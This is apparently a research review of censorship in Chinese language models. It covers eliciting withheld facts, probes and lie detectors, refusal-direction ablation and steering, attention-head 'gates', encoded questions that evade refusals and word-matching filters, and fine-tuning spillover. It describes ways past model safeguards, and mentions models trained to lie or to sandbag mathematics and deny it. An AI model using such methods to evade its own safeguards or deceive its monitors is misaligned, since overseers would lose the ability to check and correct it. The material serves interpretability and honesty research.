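The usual test of whether a model knows a fact it withholds is whether it states that fact under another condition, such as in another language, on another try or after different instructions. GLM-Z1 passes this test for the Tiananmen killings, which it described accurately in English. A true answer from a different model doesn't count, even if the same company made both, because the two models may have been trained on different text.

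A model can pass the test even if its false answers are not lies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to make a false statement may come to believe it, or may repeat it as a reflex. They call a statement a lie only if the model knows the truth in the context where it makes the statement. Some earlier studies required only that the model know the truth in at least one context. That looser requirement is enough to distinguish withheld knowledge from missing knowledge.

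### Recovering facts from censored models

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough test in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They had GPT-5.2 write 960 English questions on 12 sensitive subjects, then asked Alibaba's Qwen3-32B each question five times. They kept the 100 questions with the lowest accuracy scores, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 to test them.

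To list the facts that a good answer would contain, they also collected 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 mini, an American model that discusses these subjects freely, and split them into single claims. They kept claims that appeared at least three times and that Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged correct, which left more than 1,500 facts. For a question about how people in China remember the Tiananmen protests, the list included candles and the image of "Tank Man".

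Casademunt and colleagues then collected ten answers to each question from Qwen3-32B and from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a smaller model that also accepts images. Gemini scored the answers for honesty from 0 to 100, based on how accurate and complete they were. It also recorded whether each answer stated, omitted or contradicted each fact on the list. When asked normally, Qwen3-32B scored 42.8 and the smaller model 17.2, compared with 94.0 for GPT-4.1 mini.

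The researchers tried several ways to get more truthful answers. Some changed what the model read first, by telling it to be honest or by showing it earlier questions with truthful answers. Others had the model continue a piece of text instead of replying as a chat assistant. The rest changed the model itself, by training it further on examples of honesty or adjusting its internal activity. None of these techniques used information about the sensitive subjects, so any correct facts in the answers must have come from the model.

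The table shows what happened when the model first read 16 general questions with truthful answers, which it had written itself. The last column counts a fact if the ten answers stated it more often than they contradicted it.

| Model | Honesty score | Answers contradicting a listed fact | Listed facts stated across ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 42.8 → 66.1 | 36.6% → 20.7% | 68.8% → 85.9% |
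| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.2 → 25.8 | 45.4% → 48.4% | 26.5% → 49.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 15.3 → 76.9 | 37.6% → 13.1% | 26.1% → 92.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 26.9 → 74.6 | 43.9% → 17.7% | 41.3% → 87.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27.1 → 50.5 | 43.8% → 31.0% | 39.5% → 67.2% |

This was the most effective technique for Qwen3-32B. Having the model continue a text worked better for R1, which reached 82.6, and for Qwen3.5, which reached 75.6. Honesty training helped the smaller Qwen3 model most, raising its honesty score from 17.2 to 40.2 and the share of facts it stated from about 26% to 73%.

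No technique removed all the falsehoods. At best, 16.9% of Qwen3-32B's answers still contained contradictions. R1 came closest to the uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini, with contradictions in 5.6% of its answers compared with 3.9%.

Some of the techniques may have worked by disrupting the constraint rather than by making the model more honest. Filling the conversation with unrelated chat also raised honesty scores, as did training on ordinary instructions. This makes little difference to the question of what the model knows, because the facts still had to come from the model.

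The choice of questions matters more. During selection, a false answer scored 0, a refusal 50 and an accurate answer 100, so questions that Qwen3-32B always refused were unlikely to make the list. Casademunt and colleagues say they preferred questions that drew both true and false answers. If a question drew a true answer, the model knows at least something about it, so the results provide little evidence about questions that always draw a refusal. But the selection used only Qwen3-32B's answers, so it can't explain the large gains in R1 and MiniMax in the same way.

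### Invented details

Some of the recovered facts could be guesses. A model that has dropped the official tone might say, without having learned it, that a famous dissident's relatives faced surveillance, because that is easy to guess. Names and dates are much harder to guess.

Casademunt and colleagues published a set of Qwen3-32B's answers about how the authorities treated Liu Xiaobo's relatives after he won the Nobel Peace Prize. Several correctly named his wife as Liu Xia and said she was under house arrest. Seven others each gave her a different wrong name, including Zhang Lili, Wang Jie and Zhu Yu. One answer said Liu died in 2021, but he died in 2017. The correct name appeared too often to be luck, so the model had learned it, but not well enough to produce it reliably.

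Counting listed facts can hide this problem, because an invented detail counts as a contradiction only if it conflicts with something on the list. One answer invented the name "Liu Xiaoyu" for Liu's wife and still got credit for nine facts, with no contradictions. The honesty score, which was 20 for this answer, is a better guide. The smaller Qwen3 model in the table also looks less impressive by that score. After reading the examples, it stated many more of the listed facts but contradicted them just as often as before.

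Removing a constraint doesn't guarantee a true answer. Qwen3-8B, for example, made factual errors after Frank removed a component of its internal activity linked to political sensitivity.

### Recognising a false answer

A model might also show that it knows the truth by recognising its own false answers. Casademunt and colleagues showed each Qwen3 model its earlier answers, presented as another model's, and asked whether they were accurate, unbiased and not evasive. They compared its judgements with GPT-4.1 mini's. Each figure below is the average of a model's accuracy on truthful answers and its accuracy on untruthful ones, so guessing would score 50%.

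| Who judged the answers | Qwen3-32B's answers | Qwen3-VL-8B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The model that wrote them, told that another model had | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The model that wrote them, asked about its own last answer | 75.3% | 34.4% |

Qwen3-32B did almost as well as the uncensored model. The smaller model was further behind, mainly because it flagged 29% of its truthful answers as untruthful. When asked directly about its last answer, it did worse than chance, reporting errors after 52% of truthful answers but only 21% of untruthful ones.

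These judgements are weaker evidence of knowledge than a correct statement of the fact. The question also covered bias and evasion, so a model could reject an answer because it sounded like official propaganda, without knowing what had happened.

Casademunt and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to distinguish truthful answers from untruthful ones. The probes were 71.3% accurate for Qwen3-32B and 82.7% accurate for the smaller model. But on a general test of true and false statements, they scored only 0.61 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes may have detected something other than truth, such as tone.

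*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with probes trained on about 153,000 conversations, roughly half of which contained a statement that the model should have known was false. The probes were tested on six models' answers to Casademunt and colleagues' 90 questions. In all but the smallest model, a false answer received a higher score than a truthful one at least 98% of the time. The test included only answers that an AI judge considered clearly false or clearly truthful. Clearly false political answers often share an official style, which could have made them easier to tell apart from truthful ones.

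Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide a belief that was visible in the models' written reasoning. Three detectors that relied on internal activity or word probabilities had median accuracies of 81% to 85% when models lied on instruction, but 50% to 65% on these trained models. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

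Hollinsworth and colleagues' newer probes did much better on models of this kind, scoring above 0.90 on five of eight. On a model trained to do badly at mathematics and deny it, their probe scored only 0.63, but 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. They suggest that the model may not have believed it had this goal until it saw the example. A censored model could likewise know a fact in one conversation and not be actively aware of it in another, so its false answer there would not quite be a lie.

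### Telling opinion from organising

A model may also refuse a request because it misunderstands what the request involves. Liu and colleagues tested this by asking the four Chinese models to classify the study's requests for political help instead of carrying them out. The models read each request in Chinese and had to say whether fulfilling it would help people organise. The researchers worded this question in two ways.

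DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 classified every request. They correctly labelled 95.2% of the requests that didn't involve organising (617 of 648) and all but one of the 648 that did. Liu and colleagues describe the 95.2% as a result about criticism, but the requests that didn't involve organising also include opinion pieces that support the government.

The same three models had refused 20.6% of the requests that they labelled as not mobilising people (35.1% for DeepSeek, 17.6% for Qwen and 7.9% for Kimi). These figures are provisional, because the labels come from the Chinese versions of the requests and the refusals from the English versions. The models labelled requests accurately, so they probably did not refuse because they mistook opinion for organising. They may have refused because the requests were about China, which raised the refusal rate far more than organising did.

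Doubao's results are harder to interpret. It declined to classify requests 62 times, and 61 of those requests involved organising people in China. It classified all the non-political requests, including those set in China. Its restrictions apparently covered even describing a political request, so the test can't show whether it understood the requests it wouldn't label.

Knowing how to help with a petition is different from knowing what happened in 1989, because it doesn't depend on any censored fact. Kimi was able to do the task, since it planned a petition for a Canadian city.

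### DeepSeek's visible reasoning

Withheld information may also appear in the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 writes out. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) compared this reasoning with R1's final answers. In February and March 2025, the researchers asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics, each covered by at least one article that the Chinese authorities had suppressed.

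For 12 topics, R1 returned neither reasoning nor an answer. In every other case, the reasoning contained at least one word from the topic. In 72 cases, 11.1% of the total, the final answer omitted every topic word that had appeared in the reasoning. These omissions were most common for topics about the legal system, politics and history, and never occurred with 20 comparison topics, such as the September 11 attacks.

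The 72 cases are good evidence that R1 sometimes changes the subject, but weaker evidence that it knows the facts. Reasoning that repeats a topic's words shows only that the model has registered the question. The method can also miss answers that stay on topic but omit the important facts, and wrongly flag answers that discuss the topic in other words.

Qiu and colleagues therefore made a second comparison, giving R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and treating V3's response as the answer R1 should have given. R1's actual answers often lacked words that appeared in V3's, such as "fact", "transparency" and "data".

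But V3 may have added information that R1 didn't have. Its entire prompt was the reasoning, so it may also have reviewed the reasoning instead of answering the original question. The words most often missing from R1's answers included "review", "dimension" and "objective", words one would expect in a review.

On historical topics, R1's answers closely resembled V3's, although about a quarter of these topics had triggered some form of censorship. Qiu and colleagues suggest that R1's reasoning may already have drifted away from the question, because of either a filter in the model or bias in its training data, in which case it would reveal nothing about what R1 knew. In Naseh and colleagues' English tests, R1's reasoning was typically empty when the model withheld an answer.

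Casademunt and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence about R1. A later version of the model gave 26% of the listed facts when asked normally and 92% after being shown truthful answers to unrelated questions. Even if some of those facts were lucky guesses, R1 clearly contains far more information about these subjects than it usually gives.

### Facts that may be missing in Chinese

Casademunt and colleagues asked their questions in English, so their results don't show whether the models could state the same facts in Chinese. If the experiment were repeated in Chinese and the same techniques produced the fact, the model must have been withholding it. If the fact still appeared only in English, missing knowledge would be a more plausible explanation.

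Until someone runs that experiment, an explicit refusal in Chinese is better evidence that a model is withholding information than a wrong answer is, especially if the model answers freely in English.

### Which subjects the evidence covers

The 12 subjects in the experiment were Tiananmen, the Uyghurs, Xinjiang, Tibet, the Dalai Lama, Falun Gong, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Liu Xiaobo, Xi Jinping, Covid and the Great Leap Forward. The results show that the five models know many of the main facts about these subjects, but the evidence isn't equally strong for each one. Qwen3-32B failed to state about 14% of the facts even after reading the truthful examples, which is equivalent to missing every fact on 13 of the 90 questions. Each subject had at most 10 questions, so the model could know almost nothing about one of them and still have this average.

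For some subjects, individual answers give firmer evidence that a model has the information it withholds. Qwen3 usually gave false accounts of the treatment of the Uyghurs, but occasionally answered the same question truthfully. It also had information about Liu Xia's house arrest, though its recall of her name was weak.

A model's knowledge can vary from fact to fact within one subject. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) compared the probabilities that an 8-billion-parameter model assigned to true and false statements. The model strongly favoured the true statement that the Chinese government used military force against protesters at Tiananmen in 1989. It favoured a false alternative just as strongly over the true statement that discussion of the massacre is censored in mainland China. The probabilities alone can't show whether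 the model never learned about the censorship or its training made the true statement less probable.

Researchers mostly assume that models know about less famous events. Casademunt and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to choose the best-known aspects of each subject, which are also the ones English sources cover most fully. Many of Qiu and colleagues' 646 topics were specific incidents, and the only sign that R1 knew about them was that its reasoning repeated words from the question. If an incident was reported mainly in Chinese and censors then deleted the reports, a model may have had little chance to learn about it in any language.

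## How a model recognises a forbidden topic, and what an encoded question changes

If a model has a fact and withholds it, something in the model must separate the questions it answers from those it doesn't. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can search for that step, because they can read and change every number the model computes. In March 2026, Frank searched nine small models for it and described the process in three stages. The model first detects that a question is politically sensitive. It then routes the question, which means it selects a kind of response based on that detection, such as a refusal or the official narrative. Finally, it writes the response.

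GLM-Z1 answered provocative questions about Tiananmen in English but refused some in Chinese. On this account, it detects the topic in both languages but routes it differently in each. A model might not detect the topic of an encoded question. Frank acknowledges that the three stages summarise experimental results, and nobody has found three separate parts inside a model.

### Layers and directions

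A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen in a small model. Each layer uses the lists for the tokens so far and adds something to them. After the last layer, the last token's list determines the next token. These lists are the model's internal activity. In Qwen3-8B each list has 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

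Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. The more a text has to do with the concept, the further its activity lies in that direction. In a two-dimensional example, suppose the activity is h = (10, 5) and the direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length 1. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the distance along v: h·v = 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10. Activity of (4, −3) would give 0, which indicates that the concept is absent.

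To find a direction for political sensitivity, Frank compared 24 questions on six subjects, including Tiananmen, Tibet and Covid, with 24 matched questions on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't restrict. For each layer, Frank subtracted the average activity on the second group from the average on the first and scaled the result to length 1.

### Why a perfect score proves nothing

The usual evidence that a model detects a concept comes from a probe. A probe multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers by a weight chosen in training, adds the results, and classifies the question as sensitive if the total is high enough. Frank's probes classified all 48 questions correctly in all nine models, at every layer tested.

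But probes did just as well at telling food questions from technology questions, or geography from music. They also reached 100% accuracy at almost every layer of Qwen3-8B after Frank had shuffled the "sensitive" and "harmless" labels among the questions.

There are about 281 trillion ways to label 48 questions as sensitive or harmless, and the probe can fit practically all of them because it has 4,096 weights and only 48 conditions to meet. Similarly, a straight line on a sheet of paper can separate any one of three points from the other two, unless they lie in a row. But if four points are the corners of a square, no straight line separates one diagonal pair from the other. On paper, some labellings become impossible to separate once there are four points, but in 4,096 dimensions this normally takes 4,098.

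### Testing on a new topic

A better test is whether the probe works on a subject it was not trained on. Frank trained each probe on five of the six subjects, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this until every subject had been left out once.

| Model | Accuracy on left-out subjects | Hardest subject |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | None |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | None |
| GLM-Z1 | 100% | None |
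| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | Tiananmen (94%) |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | Tiananmen (94%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.9% | Xinjiang (88%) |
| GLM-4 | 94.8% | Tiananmen (81%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% | Xinjiang (75%) |

In a similar test on unseen questions, probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50%, the same as guessing, so the high scores in the table can't come from the spare weights. The models must represent something that Tiananmen, Tibet and the other subjects have in common.

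The exact figures are less reliable. Each is the score at the model's best layer, which Frank picked after seeing the results. Averaged over the middle layers, GLM-4 scored 78.8% and Phi-4-mini 83.3%, though most of the other models' scores barely changed. The groups of test questions were also very small. Their exact sizes are unclear because Frank's counts for the six subjects add up to 24 questions, not 48, but the smallest group almost certainly had no more than four.

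It's also unclear what the subjects have in common. The matched questions were about other countries or topics, so a probe could score well just by detecting that a question was about China. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) made a stricter comparison, between 579 sensitive questions about Chinese politics and 562 ordinary questions about China, and found that a large Qwen model's internal activity clearly separated the two groups.

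Some subjects are easier to recognise than others. In Qwen3-8B, Frank's probe identified Tiananmen and Covid perfectly by the third layer. Its accuracy on Tibet was only 62.5% in layers 6 to 9, and rose to 87.5% by layer 12. Frank suggests that some topics have more distinctive wording. A probe could pick out "Tiananmen" from the word alone, but recognising a question about Tibet as sensitive may take more processing.

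### Detection without refusal

The scores are a poor predictor of how a model responds. Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini both scored 99.0%, but in Chinese Qwen2.5-7B mostly produced propaganda, while Phi-4-mini mostly evaded the questions. GLM-4 scored lower than both and mostly gave accurate answers.

Frank's clearest example is Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI. Probes on the model detected political content, but it refused none of the English prompts and only about 6% of the Chinese ones. Frank concludes that Yi's post-training never connected the topic to a constraint. If so, detection and routing are learned separately, and a model can learn to detect a topic from ordinary text without learning to route it.

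However, this conclusion rests on refusals. Frank doesn't give a steering score for Yi, and the Qwen3.5 models also refused nothing but repeated the official line in every Chinese answer. Yi might do the same to some extent. Frank left Yi out of the main results because of problems with the data, and the table of left-out subjects doesn't include Yi. Phi-4-mini, an American model, is a firmer example of detection without a Chinese political constraint.

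### Removing a direction

A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers remove the direction while the model is working and see whether its answers change. This is ablation, and Frank used the formula

h′ = h − a(h·v)v

where h is the original activity, v the direction, h′ the altered activity and a the strength of the removal. In the example, h·v is 10, so (h·v)v is 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8). At a strength of 1, h′ = (10, 5) − (6, 8) = (4, −3). The activity along v is now 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0. The concept has gone, and the rest of the activity is untouched.

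Frank's main tests on Qwen3-8B used strengths from 2 to 20, not 1. At a strength of 2, h′ = (10, 5) − (12, 16) = (−2, −11), and the activity along v is −10. In general, a strength of a multiplies the activity by (1 − a), so a strength of 8 turns 10 into −70. These settings push the model hard in the opposite direction more than they remove the concept. For this reason, Frank drops the word "projection" for a similar operation in a later paper.

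Three models kept to real events after the treatment: GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini. People sorted 32 answers from before the ablation and 32 from after it:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 |
| Partly accurate | 5 | 7 |
| Evasion in line with the Party's position | 6 | 4 |
| Made up, garbled or empty | 5 | 4 |

None of the answers, before or after, replaced the event in the question with a different one. But each row gained only two answers, which could easily be chance. These gains don't support Frank's summary that the models simply answer once the censorship is gone, because many of them were already answering in English.

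The effect on refusals is hard to judge in models that rarely refused in the first place. Frank reports that removing the political direction eliminated refusals in all five models tested, while removing unrelated directions, such as one for formality, changed the refusal rate by no more than 8.3 points. But DeepSeek-R1-7B had refused only 2 of 48 prompts before the removal, and Phi-4-mini only 3. Eliminating DeepSeek's two refusals lowered its rate by 4.2 points, and removing an unrelated direction changed it by as much.

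Qwen3-8B is better evidence because it refused more often, on 23.6% of 72 prompts, and unrelated directions changed that rate by at most 2.8 points. A direction taken from Tiananmen questions alone cut refusals of those questions from about 100% to zero. A direction taken from all eight subjects in a wider set of prompts was much less effective. At one middle layer, it reduced the refusal rate only to about 18.4%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that refusals disappeared.

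Frank had also used half of the Tiananmen questions to set the strength of the ablation. Frank repeated the test with separate questions, but the model answered all of those even before the ablation, so there were no refusals to remove.

### Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen

When Qwen3-8B stopped refusing, it didn't start telling the truth. Asked about Tiananmen, it described Pearl Harbor. It gave Waterloo in place of the Hundred Flowers campaign, in which Mao Zedong invited criticism in the 1950s and then punished the critics. Frank sorted 96 of its answers:

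| Answer after ablation | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong event | 39% |
| Right event, wrong date | 20% |
| Lost the topic altogether | 14% |
| Garbled | 19% |
| Evasion | 1% |
| Accurate | 1% |

Elsewhere Frank says that 72% of the answers had a wrong event or a wrong date, but the rows for those two errors add up to 59%. The 72% probably also includes the answers that lost the topic.

Frank's explanation is that in Qwen3-8B the direction carries facts as well as sensitivity, so removing the signal for "this is about Tiananmen" also removes the knowledge that Tiananmen is in China and that students protested there. Another possible explanation is that the treatment was too strong. The 96 answers come from tests at several strengths, and at 20 the model's text started to become incoherent. A model pushed far beyond zero might produce wrong events even if the direction held no facts. As a partial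 check, Frank removed the direction for harmful requests instead, which produced no wrong events and 6% wrong dates. But the same strength can mean a larger push along one direction than along another, so this check doesn't rule out strength as the cause.

Other work on Qwen3-8B suggests that its censorship can be separated from its knowledge. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared the activity of Qwen and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on the same text. Their method breaks this activity into many thousands of small components, called features, and reserves some of them for patterns that only one of the models has. They found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made Qwen answer more truthfully about Tiananmen, which it normally refused to discuss, and strengthening it made Qwen produce propaganda,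 even when asked about another country.

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, reports that the feature appeared in all five runs of the method. On 30 test prompts, suppressing it made Qwen's answers less favourable to the Party, and they stayed coherent. The AI judge scored the answers for ideology and coherence, not accuracy, so some may have contained wrong dates. Still, a coherent and more truthful answer about Tiananmen is very different from one about Pearl Harbor. Frank's result may therefore be due as much to a broad direction and a strong intervention as to the way Qwen stores its facts.

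García-Ferrero and colleagues got a larger effect in a much bigger model, Qwen3-Next-80B, by gently pushing its activity away from withholding at 16 layers at once. On 340 sensitive prompts, the share of answers that refused, deflected or gave the official line fell from 92% to 24%. They didn't check whether the new answers were accurate. The signal they used was strongest in the deeper layers and spread across many components. The ten largest made up only 1.9% of the total, so no small group of components switches censorship on or off.

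The directions don't carry over from one model to another. When Frank applied Qwen3-8B's political direction to GLM-4, refusals went from 5 of 48 to 4. This is expected, since there is no reason for separately trained models to represent a concept along the same direction.

### A head that helps start a refusal

These experiments change a model's activity as a whole. The follow-up study, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, April 2026), looks for the parts of the model that turn detection into refusal. Its main candidates are attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Every layer has several, and Qwen3-8B has 1,152 in all.

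Frank wrote 120 pairs of questions, each with one sensitive question and one harmless one. One pair asks what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and what happened at the Berlin Wall in 1989. Frank recorded how the model began its answer to the harmless question, then measured how unlikely those same words were as the model's output after each question. If the model tends to withhold answers, a plain answer is less likely after the sensitive question. The difference between the two measurements is what an attention head has to help explain.

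The test swaps a head's activity between the two questions. If the head helps to start a refusal, giving it the activity from the harmless question should narrow the gap and make the plain answer more likely after the sensitive question. The reverse swap should make the plain answer less likely after the harmless question. A head that has both effects can start the process, while one that has only the first may just strengthen a signal that began elsewhere.

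Frank tested ten heads in Qwen3-8B, and one in layer 17, near the middle of the model, did best on the two tests combined. Frank calls this head a gate. In the table, "gap narrowed" and "gap recreated" give the results of the two swaps as a share of the original gap. The last column shows how switching off the gate affected later heads.

| Model | Questions | Gap narrowed | Gap recreated | Later heads that pushed less towards refusal |
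|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese politics | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Harmful requests | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B (Google) | Harmful requests | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The effects in Qwen3-8B are very small. The first swap, which gives the gate the harmless signal, closes the gap by about 1%, and the second widens it by a third of a percent. These effects are unlikely to be chance, because none of 10,000 random reshufflings of the results matched the gate's score. Some of the remaining gap must come from other heads and from the feed-forward blocks, the half of each layer that processes each token on its own. In a separate measurement, several of these blocks had a larger effect than the gate.

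Switching off the gate weakened the later heads by an average of 10.5%, compared with 3.9% for ten random heads at a similar depth. The gate clearly has a larger effect than a typical head, though one of the random heads reached 7.7%. Frank tested only ten of the 1,152 heads this way, so a stronger gate could exist among the others.

Switching off a single head also hardly changes what a model writes. Phi-4-mini refused 33 of 33 harmful requests normally and 32 of 33 without its gate. When Frank treated ten heads in several layers together, refusals fell to 8 of 33. In Gemma, a similar treatment of several heads only reduced refusals from 30 of 30 to 29. Frank did not test individual heads this way on Qwen's political answers.

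Changing Qwen's activity as a whole had much clearer effects. Subtracting enough of the sensitivity direction just before the gate reduced refusals of Tiananmen questions from 8 of 8 to none. Adding the direction while Qwen processed the matched harmless questions made it refuse up to three quarters of them, depending on the subject.

In the April study, Frank describes Qwen's answers after a strong subtraction as direct and factual, which conflicts with the invented events in March. Frank subtracted a fixed amount of the direction in April, while the March formula scaled the adjustment to the existing activity. AI judges also labelled the April answers, and people checked only whether the judges had identified refusals correctly, not whether the facts were right.

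The gate draws mostly on the sensitive word in a sensitive question, and on punctuation in a matched harmless one. The activity it receives has already passed through 17 earlier layers. In a set of 17 prompts, the same keyword gave different sensitivity scores depending on how the question framed it, so by that point the model responds to more than the word itself, at least when it can read the text.

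### Encoded questions

An encoded question is an ordinary question rewritten by a fixed rule that swaps its letters or words for others. Anyone who knows the rule can reverse it, so encoding counts here as a meaning-preserving change, like translation. A model has usually learned Chinese and English from vast amounts of text, but it has to work out a new code while answering.

Frank used a code that replaced letters, and put examples of it before each question so that the model could infer the rule. The study then measured how strongly the model's activity pointed in the direction that marks sensitive content:

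| Model | Questions | Plain text | Encoded | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese politics | 142.3 | 48.5 | 66% |
| Phi-4-mini | Harmful requests | 37.1 | 4.3 | 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Harmful requests | 97.6 | 28.9 | 70% |

Swapping the gate's activity also had about 99% less effect in Phi and Gemma, and 70% less in Qwen. The models stopped refusing, but they mostly treated the text as a puzzle to decode instead of answering the questions.

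Most of the 66% fall in Qwen's score must reflect something about encoded text other than reduced sensitivity, such as its odd spelling. In plain text, harmless questions scored 110.5, about 32 points below sensitive ones. The encoded sensitive questions scored 62 points below the plain harmless ones, but a question can't be less sensitive than harmless. Frank compared encoded sensitive questions with plain harmless ones. Encoding the harmless questions as well would show how much of the sensitivity signal remains.

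The Qwen figures also come from layer 35, near the end of the model and long after the gate has acted. Only a pilot with eight questions measured the gate's own layer directly. In that pilot, the encoded questions scored 5.1 and the harmless ones 7.3, so the gate received no signal that the encoded questions were sensitive.

Qwen also refused only a minority of the plain questions, which limits how many refusals encoding could remove. An automated check counted 9 refusals among the 120 plain questions and none among the encoded ones. Two people who read the plain answers counted 22 and 44 refusals. If none of the encoded answers was a refusal, encoding removed the refusal for between 7.5% and 37% of the questions, depending on the count used. Frank also inspected encoded answers by hand and found mostly attempts at decoding, but had people label only the plain ones.

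### Never understood, or understood too late

The results have two possible explanations. The model may never have decoded the question's meaning, in which case it had nothing to refuse. Or it may have decoded the meaning in its later layers, after the gate had acted. Only the second would be a failure of the constraint.

Small models are poor at reading codes, which favours the first explanation. *Rashid* (2026) tested a model on encoded text in several languages, with instructions to decipher it before translating. When the original was in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, the model consistently identified it as English. That task was harder than Frank's, because the model had to work out both the code and the language.

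*ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested models of about Qwen3-8B's size on a milder code that replaced only some of the words. In one version each word always had the same replacement, so a model could learn the code from examples, while in the other the replacements were random. With 20 examples, models did better on the learnable version in 13 of 16 tests, but never by more than 9.5 percentage points, so they had learned some of the code but not enough to read it fluently. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters gained no more from the learnable code than one with 8 billion.

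Fang and colleagues also found weak signs of decoding inside the models, so the second explanation remains possible. Frank's layer-by-layer measurements are also consistent with it. In Phi-4-mini, encoded requests looked harmless at the gate in layer 13, but their scores rose above those of harmless requests in layers 24 to 29. In the small Qwen pilot, the score reached 29% of its plain-text value by layer 35. One would expect this pattern if the meaning emerged late.

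*ALICE* (2025) reports that in a network built only to solve such codes, the early layers process single letters and short sequences, and structures resembling words form in the later layers. A general language model may not decode text the same way, but if it does, the words would appear too late for a gate in the middle layers to detect them.

However, a rising score doesn't prove that the model has understood the question. The layers that work on a puzzle may shift the activity in the same direction for unrelated reasons, and Frank doesn't rule out either explanation.

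Frank also tried to restore refusals by giving the gate the activity it had shown on the plain question. In Phi-4-mini, this raised the number of refusals from none to 58 out of 120 encoded requests, as counted by an automated check. The missing signal at the gate is therefore one reason Phi stopped refusing. The test doesn't show whether Phi understood the requests, because the transplanted signal could trigger a refusal of any text. In Qwen3-8B, the same treatment restored no refusals, even when applied to ten heads at once. Little can be concluded from this, because Qwen refused so few requests in plain text and the treatment covered only the last token.

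Asking harmless questions in the same code would help to decide between the explanations. If a model can't answer those, it can't read the code, and its failure to refuse the sensitive questions isn't evidence about its constraint. If it answers the harmless questions correctly and also answers sensitive ones that it refuses in plain text, then it has understood them and the constraint did not take effect. The models in Frank's study mostly produced attempts at decoding, so they may not have got far enough for this comparison.

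The measurements also stop at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. If the model decodes the question in its reply, the plain version is then in its context, and the gate has a second chance to act. A reasoning model, which writes at length before answering, would have more opportunity to decode the question than the small models tested here.

All of these findings come from one encoding and three models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Only Qwen received political questions, while Phi and Gemma received harmful requests. Frank tried two other encodings on Qwen with eight political questions and saw a similar drop in the signal, but eight questions are too few to generalise from.

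### A filter that matches words

A service filter that looks for forbidden words misses encoded questions because the words don't appear in them, whether or not the model behind the filter can read the code. If the filter also checks the answer, as DeepSeek's does, it may catch forbidden words there.

The campaign group MRC Free Speech America gave DeepSeek's chatbot seven encoded prompts. Each time, the chatbot began to answer and then erased what it had written, once just after displaying the date of the Tiananmen massacre. The encoded prompts got past any check on the question, the model decoded them, and the filter caught the plain words in the answer. Newser's *DeepSeek Knows All. But Don't Ask About Tiananmen* summarises a Guardian report of the opposite case, in which an answer about "Tank Man" in altered spelling stayed on the screen. Both are anecdotes, but they are consistent with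 a filter that checks spelling rather than meaning.

The model in those tests was far larger than any of Frank's three and could read the encoded text. It also started to answer, so its own training hadn't stopped it in those cases. An outsider can see this with a hosted model only when the answer appears before the filter removes it.

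## How far training on a few forbidden topics spreads

A constraint taught from a limited set of examples may miss cases the developer wanted it to cover, or affect cases the developer didn't intend it to.

Most of the inconsistencies between languages, wordings and encodings look like cases that the training missed. DeepSeek's R1 shows a different kind of inconsistency, which depends on the task. It withheld nearly all its answers to direct questions on sensitive topics, but Naseh and colleagues saw no censorship when they asked it to summarise or translate texts on those topics. The texts were 55 Wikipedia pages and 1,965 articles from an archive of material deleted from the Chinese internet.

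Spillover is the opposite failure, in which training changes how a model handles subjects or tasks it did not target. Outsiders can't easily measure it because Chinese developers don't publish their training examples, so the clearest evidence comes from a small model that outside researchers constrained.

### Ten examples about Taiwan

Naseh and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, and 1,000 difficult questions with worked reasoning that an earlier project had used to teach models to reason. They added up to 30 questions about Taiwan, each paired with R1's censored response, which gave the official line without any reasoning. They trained the model for five passes through the combined set, then asked it 200 other questions about Taiwan and used GPT-4.1 to judge whether the model withheld the answer.

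| Taiwan examples added | Answers withheld on 200 new Taiwan questions |
|---|---|
| 10, chosen at random | 164 (82.0%) |
| 10, chosen to cover different aspects of the subject | 169 (84.5%) |
| 10, each with the same one-sentence refusal | 197 (98.5%) |
| 30, chosen at random | 191 (95.5%) |

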